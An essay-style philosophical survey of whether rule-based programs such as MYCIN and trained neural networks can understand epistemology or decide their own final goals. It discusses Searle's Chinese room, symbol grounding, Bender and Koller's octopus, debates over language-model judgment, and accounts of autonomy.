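# Whether a rule-based or learning-based system can understand epistemology or decide its own goals

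## What it means to understand, and to decide one's own goals

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how knowledge differs from mere belief, what counts as evidence, and what justifies a belief. Whether a machine could understand epistemology is a narrow form of an older question, whether machines can think. Alan Turing asked it in 1950, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what would settle it. A separate question is whether a program, instead of carrying out tasks people give it, could decide for itself what to pursue, for example by taking up a project that nobody assigned.

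Part of the disagreement on both questions is about words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that different disciplines use terms such as "understanding" and "reasoning" in different senses, so knowledgeable people who examine the same system can reach opposite conclusions. Answering either question first requires distinguishing the senses of these terms and the kinds of machine involved.

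### Written rules and trained parameters

A rule-based system is a program whose behaviour comes from explicit rules that people wrote. MYCIN, a program of the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections, had about 500 of them. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one both as code and in English. It amounts to this:

IF the organism is gram-negative (it does not keep the dye in a standard laboratory stain), AND it is rod-shaped, AND it is anaerobic, THEN there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it belongs to the group called bacteroides.

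A strength of 1 would mean certainty. Typically, a medical expert supplied the knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into code. A doctor who wondered why the program had reached a conclusion could call up the rule and read it.

A learning-based system gets its behaviour from numbers that a training procedure adjusts. Suppose a program has to predict the distance *d*, in metres, that a dropped stone falls in *t* seconds. Its designer has given it the formula *d* = *w* × *t*², where *w* is an adjustable number, or parameter. With *w* at 3, the program predicts a fall of 12 metres after two seconds, but the true figure, ignoring air resistance, is 19.6. The procedure therefore raises *w* a little, say to 3.6, which brings the prediction up to 14.4, and then moves on to another example. After enough examples, *w* settles near 4.9, which is half the acceleration due to gravity, without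 anyone having entered that value.

Neural networks learn in much the same way, but with far more parameters and no formula designed for the task. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error. For a language model, the first stage of training measures how badly the network predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. Further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers teaches it to follow instructions.

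A trained network is a program, just as MYCIN is. A computer runs it by multiplying and adding numbers in an order that programmers laid down. Both systems therefore "only follow rules", but saying so explains very little unless we specify which rules, and at what level of description.

The usual scheme for describing a system at different levels comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) restates it, one can describe a system by its input–output mapping (which answer goes with which question), by the processing that produces this mapping, or by its physical realisation, which might be code on a laptop or a person sorting index cards. MYCIN's written rules belong to the processing level and concern bacteria, whereas a network's written rules concern arithmetic, and anything in it that concerns bacteria lies in its weights, which no one wrote and no one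 can simply read. The levels are also harder to separate in networks than in older programs, since networks blur the line between the processing and its realisation, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. A system can also look different from one level to the next. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), a network may use no symbols in its processing and still approximate a system of symbolic rules so well that the rules help explain its behaviour.

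Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake they call the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that predicting words is all a network does because it learned by predicting words. The training objective shaped the system but doesn't fully describe what the system ended up doing, just as "it reduces its error on falling stones" doesn't tell you that *w* has become 4.9. This is no reason to think that networks understand anything, but an argument that they don't needs more than "it's just arithmetic".

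### What counts as understanding

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues sort the rival accounts of understanding by four ingredients. They treat two of these as the core accounts, which people can combine. One is an internal model, meaning something inside the system that mirrors how the parts of a subject depend on one another. The other is the ability to answer questions, solve problems and cope with new cases.

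One may add a requirement about causal history to either core. On this view, an image classifier that outputs "class 949" has learned something about strawberries because the training pictures with that label were pictures of strawberries. One may also require experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter "You don't know what love is" means that the girl hasn't experienced love, even if she can use the word correctly.

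Their main example is a thought experiment about which of two programs has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of recorded falls and returns the entry for the time requested. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the falls recorded in the table.

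Two imaginary scientists accept all of these facts and still disagree. Dr Benchmark thinks performance is at least part of understanding itself, and so picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because of its internal workings, since he or she thinks performance is only a sign of understanding. More tests of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

An internal-model account supports Dr Decode's view. EQUATION's formula represents how distance depends on time (double the time and the object falls four times as far), while the table leaves that dependence implicit at best. The ability account supports Dr Benchmark's view less than it first appears to, because researchers seldom treat a test score as the whole of an ability. They read it as evidence of an ability that extends beyond the questions on the test. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP can't return a distance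 for a fall of 2.5 seconds, but EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, which is about right for a stone.

Causal history gives a more divided answer. If people measured every entry in its table, LOOK-UP is directly linked to real objects falling through air, which perhaps gives it a narrow understanding of those falls, though hardly of gravity. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION came from, but its formula is good evidence that it was ultimately based on measurements. Experience doesn't distinguish the two programs. Chen and colleagues come closest to using that criterion when they compare LOOK-UP with the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows a book of instructions to answer messages in Chinese that he doesn't understand.

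EQUATION therefore seems to have the better claim to understanding, and LOOK-UP wins only if all that matters is the score on one fixed set of questions. But EQUATION's claim is modest. Its formula is strictly false of objects in air, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding is factive (requires truth). A correct formula is also not enough if the system doesn't use it. We would hesitate to say that a student understands Newton's law of gravitation if she keeps misapplying it, even if a scan showed the law somehow encoded in her brain.

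EQUATION also does badly by a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, which holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. A physicist can see that a stone dropped from higher up will hit the ground at a higher speed, but EQUATION can only do the exact calculation. Krenn and Champion (2026), who discuss this criterion in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, extend the concern, arguing that even if an oracle correctly predicted every experiment in particle physics, physicists would still want to know how it did so.

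This suggests that understanding comes in degrees, and that anyone who says a system understands something should specify what exactly. A system that "understands falling objects" might understand a particular set of falls, all falls near the ground, or gravity.

### Understanding epistemology in particular

Epistemology is an awkward target, because there are at least three quite different things a system might do with it.

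A system might state theories of epistemology, such as what philosophers mean by justification or why a belief that is true by luck doesn't seem to be knowledge. Stating them fluently is weak evidence of understanding by itself, because a printed encyclopedia contains the same sentences and understands nothing.

Applying the concepts to other people requires more. Suppose Ana looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and forms the true belief that it is three o'clock. Someone who grasps what knowledge is can say that her belief is true, that she still doesn't know the time, and what would have to be different for her to know it. Stock examples soon fail to cover new cases like this, much as LOOK-UP's table does.

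The most demanding of the three is governing one's own beliefs by epistemic standards, which means weighing sources, matching confidence to evidence, and dropping a conclusion when its support fails. In people, this doesn't always come with the other two. A detective may weigh evidence carefully without having studied any theory of justification, while a professor of epistemology may believe gossip too readily.

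Sceptics about language models tend to object most strongly to the claim that the models govern their own beliefs. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the models as producing fluent and convincing answers without the processes by which people form, test and revise beliefs. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that explicit norms can govern how a system weighs evidence and expresses confidence whether or not it has real beliefs. Self-government in this sense can be observed from outside, but a system could pass every test of it without showing whether it has beliefs.

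The standard for good self-government is also unsettled. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an AI agent, a system that chooses actions over many steps, checking a software library for security holes. The agent reasons soundly from the source code and concludes that attackers could exploit one of the functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without identifying a specific error. The warning is misleading, but the agent cannot know this. The part of the agent that assesses the agent's conclusions accepts the warning, yet the agent still believes that the function is exploitable.

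In this condition, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia, an agent believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify it. The natural remedy is a rule that the agent must drop the belief. Some epistemologists would endorse that here, some would say the agent should drop the mistaken self-assessment instead, and some think it may rationally keep both. Agolli argues that the rule can make an agent worse at its job. The process that keeps or drops conclusions may respond to signs of sound reasoning that the self-assessing process cannot use, and automatic deference discards that information. Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should be able to trigger another check but not delete the conclusion. If that is right, a machine that always deferred to its own doubts would sometimes judge evidence poorly.

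### Deciding one's own goals

People freely attribute goals to machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* observes that we speak of heat-seeking missiles and of thermostats that try to keep a room within a set range. When we describe a thermostat this way, we don't mean that it chose the range.

Even quite simple programs can choose subgoals, which are goals that serve as means to another goal. Van Melle writes that when one of MYCIN's rules needs a fact that the program lacks, it "sets up a subgoal" to find that fact. MYCIN then tried other rules and, if they failed, asked the doctor. It could also use rules about rules, which reordered or shortened the list of rules it would try for a given goal, but all of this served a purpose that people had fixed.

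It is a different matter for a system to choose its own task when it has time and tools but no instruction. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) proposes measuring this self-direction separately from capability, since a very capable system may do nothing until someone prompts it. The key test removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system's internal state still produces activity. Schedules are removed because a program that posts a quotation every hour acts without a prompt but hasn't chosen anything. Only one of the six products passed, a companion program called Airi. Presgraves built Airi and did all the scoring alone, so the ranking deserves little weight, but the distinction between self-direction and capability is a good one.

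An agent's final goals are the ones it pursues for their own sake. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig observes that engineers call a machine autonomous when it can choose its actions without human guidance, in pursuit of a purpose that somebody else has set. A self-driving car, for example, decides when to brake but not whether to provide transport. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, which Kant described as the capacity to "give oneself the law". Totschnig calls this full autonomy, the capacity to decide what one's final goal will be. Totschnig's example is an agent that decides by itself to pursue a project such as attaining knowledge or realising justice. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar distinction between weak and strong autonomy.

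The conduct in Totschnig's example can fit two of these grades, and an observer can't tell which from the conduct alone. A program might, without being told to, begin a long study of how ants navigate. It may do so because its training rewarded it for reducing its prediction errors and ants are hard to predict. It has then chosen a task, under a final goal that came from its designers. But if it started out with some other aim and has come to value knowledge for its own sake, it has chosen a final goal.

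Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, builds on the philosopher Margaret Boden and treats self-government as a matter of degree. An agent has more of it the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose within the agent instead of from an outside design, and the more it can reflect on them and change them. Learning from experience favours learning-based systems, but Wheeler thought, before today's language models, that the best models of reflection arguably still came from rule-based AI. Wheeler also thinks that Boden's three criteria fall short of full autonomy, which would require an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it as evidence comes in. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI deny that a rational machine would ever revise its final goal, since doing so would work against that goal, but Totschnig disputes this.

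The questions of whether a system can understand and whether it can decide its own goals may well have different answers. Krenn and Champion list understanding and motivation as separate problems for anyone who wants to build an artificial scientist. In the future they picture, such systems explore nature without human input, but people still set the grand directions. Those machines might understand a great deal and choose none of their final goals. A program that draws its final goal at random from a long list has a goal that no person picked, but it need not understand that goal, and most of us would hesitate to say that it had *decided* anything. A system could understand a subject thoroughly without ever choosing a goal, but if deciding means weighing a goal against others for reasons, then choosing a final goal takes some understanding.

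## The argument that processing symbols is not understanding

People who deny that machines understand anything often rely, knowingly or not, on an argument by the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the view, which he called strong AI, that a computer running the right program literally understands things. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of this kind would use stored information about what usually happens in restaurants to answer that he didn't, even though that isn't stated in the story.

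### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked alone in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to send back. He doesn't know that the batches are a restaurant script, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he sends back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's.

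The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, yet he understands the English and none of the Chinese. So understanding can't consist in giving good answers. It doesn't seem to consist in following a program either, since he follows one only when answering in Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the core of the argument roughly like this:

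1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of the argument. He said that programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols by their shape, while minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things. He argued that since form alone isn't enough for content, a program alone isn't enough for a mind. The Chinese room is meant to support the premise about form and content.

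Searle's conclusion is narrower than many people assume. He denies only that running a program is ever enough for thought. He thinks that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he allows that Martians or an artificial nervous system might think too. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees (his French is worse than his English, and his German is worse still), but he says that the computer's understanding is "zero."

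### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

Searle presented the example at several universities and collected the objections, one of which is the systems reply. According to this reply, the man is only part of a larger system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise all of it and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, and so neither would the system, since it would be just a part of him.

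The last step is the weak one, since a part of a person can do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains may solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole, also a philosopher, imagines people outside asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The replies wouldn't give Searle's height or breakfast. If the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, and we can't tell from his ignorance of Chinese whether that someone exists.

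Searle answers the systems reply by saying that the part of him that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if taking in inputs and producing outputs by a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. But the first point assumes what his critics deny, and a stomach, unlike the room, doesn't answer questions. The systems reply therefore shows that Searle hasn't proved his conclusion, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands. The exchange remains undecided because the only evidence that anything other than Searle himself understands is what the room writes, and Searle rejects evidence of that kind.

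According to the robot reply, a computer's symbols might come to mean something if the computer were connected to the world through a robot's camera, arms and legs. Searle notes that this gives up strong AI as he defined it, since the program alone is no longer supposed to be enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation, replied that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong causal link between symbols and world. It doesn't follow that every link would fail, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which was the right one.

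This dispute cannot be settled without first settling what meaning is. Many philosophers hold that an inner state is about hamburgers partly because of its causal connections to hamburgers. On that view, the robot's states might be about hamburgers even though the man in its head does not know it. Searle ties meaning to consciousness, so he gives the man's ignorance a lot of weight.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. Searle replaces the computer with a huge system of water pipes and a man who opens and closes the valves according to the rules. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

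Searle's case is weaker here, because he is no longer reporting what he would fail to understand. He is relying on our sense that plumbing doesn't understand things. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland think we shouldn't trust that sense. They describe a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong, because he is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. The example shows only that an intuition like Searle's could mislead us. We don't know whether the brain produces understanding through its pattern of activity or through something about its biology, and we would need to know that to settle the matter.

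Some critics also object that if a system without understanding could behave exactly like one that has it, evolution could never have favoured understanding. I don't find this very persuasive. Evolution favoured hearts even though a mechanical pump can do the same work. Understanding may have been how our ancestors behaved intelligently.

### Does it matter whether people wrote the rules?

Schank's program was rule-based. The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark think that Searle was right about such programs but wrong about neural networks, which work more like brains. But the man in the room could also run a neural network. His book would give him a number for each Chinese character, a very long list of weights, and instructions to multiply and add, and he would then look up which character matches the result. A single sentence would take him far longer than a lifetime, and he would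 learn no Chinese. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts that, for networks whose units all work at once, Searle imagines a "Chinese gym" full of people and says that neither the people nor the gym would understand Chinese.

So Searle's argument applies equally to written rules and trained weights. If we can infer from the man's ignorance that the system understands nothing, then neither kind of program understands, and otherwise the argument doesn't count against either. One kind may still be a better candidate for understanding than the other. Schank's program could handle only a few sorts of question about restaurants, which is a good reason to doubt that it understood hamburgers, whether or not Searle's argument works.

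### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks where the meaning of a symbol could come from. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as your first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. You look up the word for zebra and find the characters for "horse" and "stripes". You look those up and find more characters, without ever learning what any of them means. People can decipher lost languages from texts alone because they already speak another language and know what the world is like. Harnad adds in a footnote that access to the whole of Chinese literature wouldn't help either.

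Harnad thinks the problem has a solution, because not every word needs its own connection to the world. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) explains that we need to learn only some words by means other than definitions, probably through the senses, and can get the rest from definitions. Harnad says that to ground "horse", a system needs a sensory record of the shapes that horses cast on the eye, which lets it compare one horse with another, and a detector for the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. If it has also grounded "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from the definition, and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

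MYCIN has Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Its symbol for "gram-negative" is connected to other symbols and to questions for the doctor, but it is tied to actual bacteria only because a person has looked at a stained sample.

Harnad exempts neural networks from his criticism, as long as they aren't intended as symbol systems, and suggests using them to learn the feature detectors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Searle's criticism covers both kinds of AI, while Harnad's covers only the symbolic kind. But the networks in Harnad's proposal learn names from sensory input, whereas a language model is first trained only on text. Storing words as numbers doesn't connect them to the things they name. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), several authors have extended the problem to representations that aren't symbols, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for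 Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats text itself as ungrounded. I think they're right, because Harnad's problem depends on what a system has been connected to, and a network trained only on text is in much the same position as the person with the dictionary.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) make a similar argument about language models. They take meaning to be the relation between a linguistic form, such as a string of letters, and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.

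Bender and Koller argue that learning from the form of language alone can't, even in principle, teach a system meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. But when A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks B to build one and report back, or later asks for urgent help making a weapon out of sticks because a bear is attacking, the octopus can't work out anything useful to say, because it has no idea what coconuts, sticks or bears are.

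One of the argument's two claims is that the octopus would fail in new situations. This has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models. Current models give sensible advice when asked how to fend off a bear with sticks, because their training text, unlike the islanders' messages, includes a great deal about bears, sticks and weapons.

The other claim, that the octopus wouldn't know what the words mean even if it answered well, doesn't depend on any prediction. It is strongest for reference, meaning which things in the world a word picks out. Nothing in the messages connects the word "coconut" to actual coconuts, however well the octopus knows their pattern. The claim is weaker for the relations between concepts, because those do leave traces in text. This matters for epistemology, which deals largely with such relations. For example, anyone who knows something also believes it,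 and what they know must be true. An octopus that listened to enough conversations about who knew what, and how, might have much less trouble with "knowledge" than with "coconut". That would still leave open whether it understood the relations or only reproduced sentences about them.

The octopus argument is about learning from text, so unlike Harnad's argument, it doesn't apply to MYCIN, whose rules came from experts who knew what the words meant. It also doesn't quite fit today's language models, because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict strings. Most models now also learn from human rankings of their answers, which carry some information about what people meant by their questions.

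### Cameras, bodies and tools

Many systems now take in more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "language model" loosely enough to include models that process images and commands to tools. The agents it describes also observe the effects of their actions and adapt to them. Do such systems have the contact with the world that the octopus lacked?

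Searle would deny that cameras and microphones let a program understand. On his view, as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it, they supply "just more Chinese". A picture does reach a network as a grid of numbers, but it reaches the brain as nerve impulses, and no single neuron knows what they are about. Searle replies that brains have causal powers that programs lack, though he doesn't claim to know exactly what those are. So his objection to cameras rests on his view of biology, and people who don't share that view have little reason to accept the objection.

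Harnad leans towards yes, but he thinks that plugging a camera into a finished symbol system misses the difficult part, which is picking out the things that the symbols refer to. A system that could recognise, sort, handle and describe things as well as people do would pass what he calls the Total Turing Test, and its symbols would be grounded. By this standard, a model that can label photographs of horses has some of the abilities needed to ground the word "horse". Harnad says that even passing the test would not guarantee subjective meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later argued that a grounded robot would still lack feeling.

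Tools give AI systems a different kind of contact with the world. Suppose an agent writes a program, runs it, gets an error message and rewrites the faulty line. The message is only text, but it depends on what the program did, and the agent's next step depends on the message. The octopus couldn't get this kind of feedback because it couldn't build the catapult and see whether it worked. Running programs gives an agent good contact with software but poor contact with physical objects such as coconuts. So I doubt that whether AI systems are "in touch with the world" has the same answer for every part of the world.

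### Judgment without the work of judging

A more recent version of the sceptical argument is about judgment instead of the meaning of words. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc argue that language models produce what looks like judgment without the operations that make human judgment answerable to the world. They name seven differences:

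- Grounding: people start from perception and social contact, and models start from text.
- Parsing: people take in a whole situation, while a model's software mechanically cuts text into pieces.
- Experience: people draw on remembered events and an intuitive grasp of objects and other minds. Models draw on statistical associations.
- Motivation: emotions and goals direct human judgment, and models have no aims of their own.
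- Causality: people reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise, whereas models depend on correlations.
- Metacognition: people can notice that they are unsure and suspend judgment, but models must always produce an output.
- Value: human judgments reflect commitments and have real stakes for the person judging. A model's are predictions of the next piece of text.

Some of these are plainly true. A language model has no childhood to remember, and it doesn't lose its licence if it gives bad medical advice. Others are claims about what training can't produce, which a description of the architecture doesn't establish. In the case of metacognition, for example, a model that must always produce an output can still decline to answer, because "I don't know" is an output. The three authors regard such statements as having no internal signal of confidence behind them. That may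 be true of only some models, and finding out which ones requires examining them.

They also describe text generation as a random walk from word to word, in which nothing internal separates a true continuation from a false one. Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object that this picture is too crude, because the probability of each word depends on many layers of processing applied to all the preceding text, though what those layers compute is in dispute.

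Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc use "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. They say that it persists even when the answers are accurate. Accuracy is indeed not enough for knowledge. Ana's belief about the time was accurate, but she didn't know the time because her clock had stopped. But people do learn the time from working clocks, which don't weigh evidence either. So a device's lack of judgment doesn't by itself show that the people who rely on it lack knowledge.

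### Judging the whole arrangement

In their reply, Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about fluent answers but think it rests on an unfair comparison. It compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues, instruments and institutions that catch mistakes with a bare model, without the sources, tools and people that usually surround it. Human beings also misjudge causes and express too much confidence, and much of our reliability comes from written records, replication and review. A telescope doesn't perceive anything, but astronomers can hardly do without one. Cabitza and Colombo argue that we should assess the complete practice, from the prompt through interpretation and checking to the person who answers for the result.

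Cabitza and Colombo compare two clinicians who use the same model. The first only asks it questions. The second uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's own summary, and shows where sources conflict. The second clinician must also verify and countersign any claim before it enters the medical record. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc hold that adding retrieval and tools makes a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". Cabitza and Colombo agree that the additions don't give the model beliefs, but they think the second clinician is in a much better position to know things, and this seems clearly right.

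Their reply is a little like the systems reply to Searle, since both appeal to a larger system than the one the sceptic considers. The big difference is that their system includes people who understand medicine. Cabitza and Colombo deny that the model itself understands anything, so they side with the sceptics on machine understanding.

Their account still requires us to consider what each part of the arrangement can do. If the second clinician countersigns everything without reading it, the extra check does little except show whom to blame. Someone has to be able to tell whether the guideline supports the claim. If another program takes over that job, we will have to look at what goes on inside it to know whether it can tell.

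## The argument that understanding is a kind of internal organisation

EQUATION seemed to understand falling objects better than LOOK-UP did because its formula captured how distance depends on time. The view that understanding is a kind of internal organisation applies the same reasoning to other subjects and systems. It holds that a system understands a subject when its internal structure captures how the parts of the subject relate to one another and controls what the system does. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a programmer wrote the structure or training produced it.

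### Four tests

The view draws on philosophical accounts of understanding in people. Take scurvy. Without vitamin C, the body can't make sound collagen, the protein that holds tissue together, so gums bleed and old wounds reopen. A student could memorise all this and still not understand scurvy. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, survey accounts of what she would lack, and each suggests a test:

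- James Woodward: can she answer what-if questions, such as what would have happened if the sailors had eaten lemons?
- Alison Hills: does she have cognitive control over the reasons, so that she can apply them to a child on dry land who eats only biscuits?
- Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig: does she grasp how the cause, the symptoms and the cure are connected?
- Daniel Wilkenfeld: can she recover the many facts about scurvy from one compact principle instead of storing them as a list?

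All of these require more than knowledge. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives the example of a child who hears that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child may know why the house burned down but be unable to explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. In an earlier logic, Wei writes *t* : *p* for "*t* explains *p*". Someone who knows why *p* is true knows of a particular *t* that *t* : *p*. To understand why *p* is true, they also need a second explanation, *s*, of why *t* explains *p*, written *s* : (*t* : *p*). For scurvy, *t* might be the lack of fresh fruit, and *s* the account of vitamin C and collagen. Wei's newer system adds a series of increasingly strict standards, so that one person can understand why *p* is true better than another.

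Answering what-if questions and applying reasons to new cases are abilities, and some philosophers think the right abilities are enough for understanding. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that a system can have a mind if its input–output architecture is comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supports it. Defenders of the internal view reply that if an ability extends to cases nobody has tried, something that persists inside the system must explain why.

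### Concepts, facts and principles

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from Wittgenstein's idea that understanding consists in "seeing connections", and distinguishes three tiers of understanding in language models by what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. The Golden Gate Bridge may appear in a model's input by name, as "the orange bridge in San Francisco", or in Japanese. The activity in one layer of a network is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz hold that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, called a feature. The further the point lies in the bridge's direction, the more strongly the network represents the bridge.

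A model that understands the state of the world connects its features in the way that facts connect things. If its weights make the feature for Michael Jordan activate the feature for basketball, the model has stored the fact that he played basketball. Some facts change from moment to moment, such as the positions of the discs in a board game, and the model has to keep its internal record of them up to date.

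Principled understanding connects many facts under one rule. Suppose a network has to add hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It could memorise all 144 sums. Or it could turn each hour into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, and add the angles. For 9 + 5, that gives 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This procedure also works for sums the network has never seen, and researchers have found a small network that adds in roughly this way. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding crystallised, because it is fixed once training ends. They contrast it with fluid understanding, which is finding a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem.

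One objection is that any good predictor will contain states that correlate with whatever it predicts. An expert might detect the jet stream in a climate simulation that has no variable for it, but we wouldn't say the simulation understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz therefore require more than correlation. A feature for a particular bridge should respond most strongly to that bridge, not to bridges or landmarks in general, and should help cause what the model writes about it. The feature should also be capable of error. They suggest that training makes this possible by selecting the feature for a function, which it can then perform badly.

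Rule-based programs can meet some of these standards too. EQUATION contains a principle, though only an approximate one. MYCIN's rule about bacteroides connects laboratory findings to a conclusion, but it doesn't include the reason those findings indicate that organism.

### Why trust brings the question back

Queloz and Beckmann use what they call the reintroduction argument to answer people who think we can do without the word "understanding" when we talk about AI. Some of these people hold that mathematical or statistical terms describe language models better, and others that it doesn't matter what happens inside a model as long as its answers are good. Queloz and Beckmann's example is a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case. Suppose the patient has bruises and bleeding gums, and the model suggests scurvy, which the doctor has never seen. She then has to decide whether to trust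 the suggestion.

1. A mathematical description of the model won't help her. The same kinds of multiplication and addition produce good diagnoses and absurd ones.
2. Calling the process "pattern-matching" won't help either, unless she can separate matching that follows the causes of disease from matching that follows the wording of the question. But this is the difference between understanding and parroting under another name.
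3. A score of 95% on a medical test isn't enough, because a model can get a high score by using shortcuts that fail on unusual patients.
4. She could look at how the model did on similar patients. But if this is scurvy, the similar patients are malnourished, and if it is leukaemia, they have blood cancers. To know which patients are similar, she needs the diagnosis that she is asking for.
5. So she has to ask about the process that produced the answer. Does the answer depend on what causes the disease? Would it survive a harmless change of wording? Does it fit what the model says about treatment? These are the philosophers' tests again.

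Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who sorts trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones ends up using the concept of understanding, or a close descendant of it, whatever they call it.

This is a good argument against ignoring what happens inside a model, but a weaker one against denying that models understand. We also need to know whether a thermometer works properly before we trust it, and nobody thinks it understands heat. One reply is that a thermometer does one simple job, whereas the doctor needs a model that can cope with cases nobody foresaw. That seems right, but it shows only that we need a concept to guide trust, which is just one of the things we use "understanding" for.

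### One verdict from many voices

Queloz and Beckmann's proposed concept is meant to fit systems that have no single place where understanding happens. They compare a language model to a jury with a new panel every day. Each panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own, some expert and some foolish. No juror sees the whole case, yet the jury has to deliver one verdict. The panels correspond to the layers of the network, and the notes to the features that pass between them. They call such a system polyphonic, meaning many-voiced.

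They use "sound circuitry" for a set of features, connections and procedures that correspond, and not by accident, to the parts of a subject that matter for some task. If this circuitry were in charge, it would reliably give correct answers. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when four conditions hold:

- It contains sound circuitry for the task.
- The case activates that circuitry.
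- The model applies the circuitry correctly to the case.
- The circuitry controls the output.

A wrong answer isn't enough to identify which condition failed. The expert juror may be missing, silent, working from a garbled account of the case, outvoted, or out of time. The juror can run out of time when a model must answer without intermediate reasoning. The remedy then is to allow more reasoning steps, whereas a missing expert requires deeper training.

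Understanding in this sense depends on how accurate and general a model's internal circuitry is, and on how reliably that circuitry determines the model's answers. A model that uses accurate, general circuitry only some of the time may give the same uneven answers as one that reliably uses less accurate, narrower circuitry.

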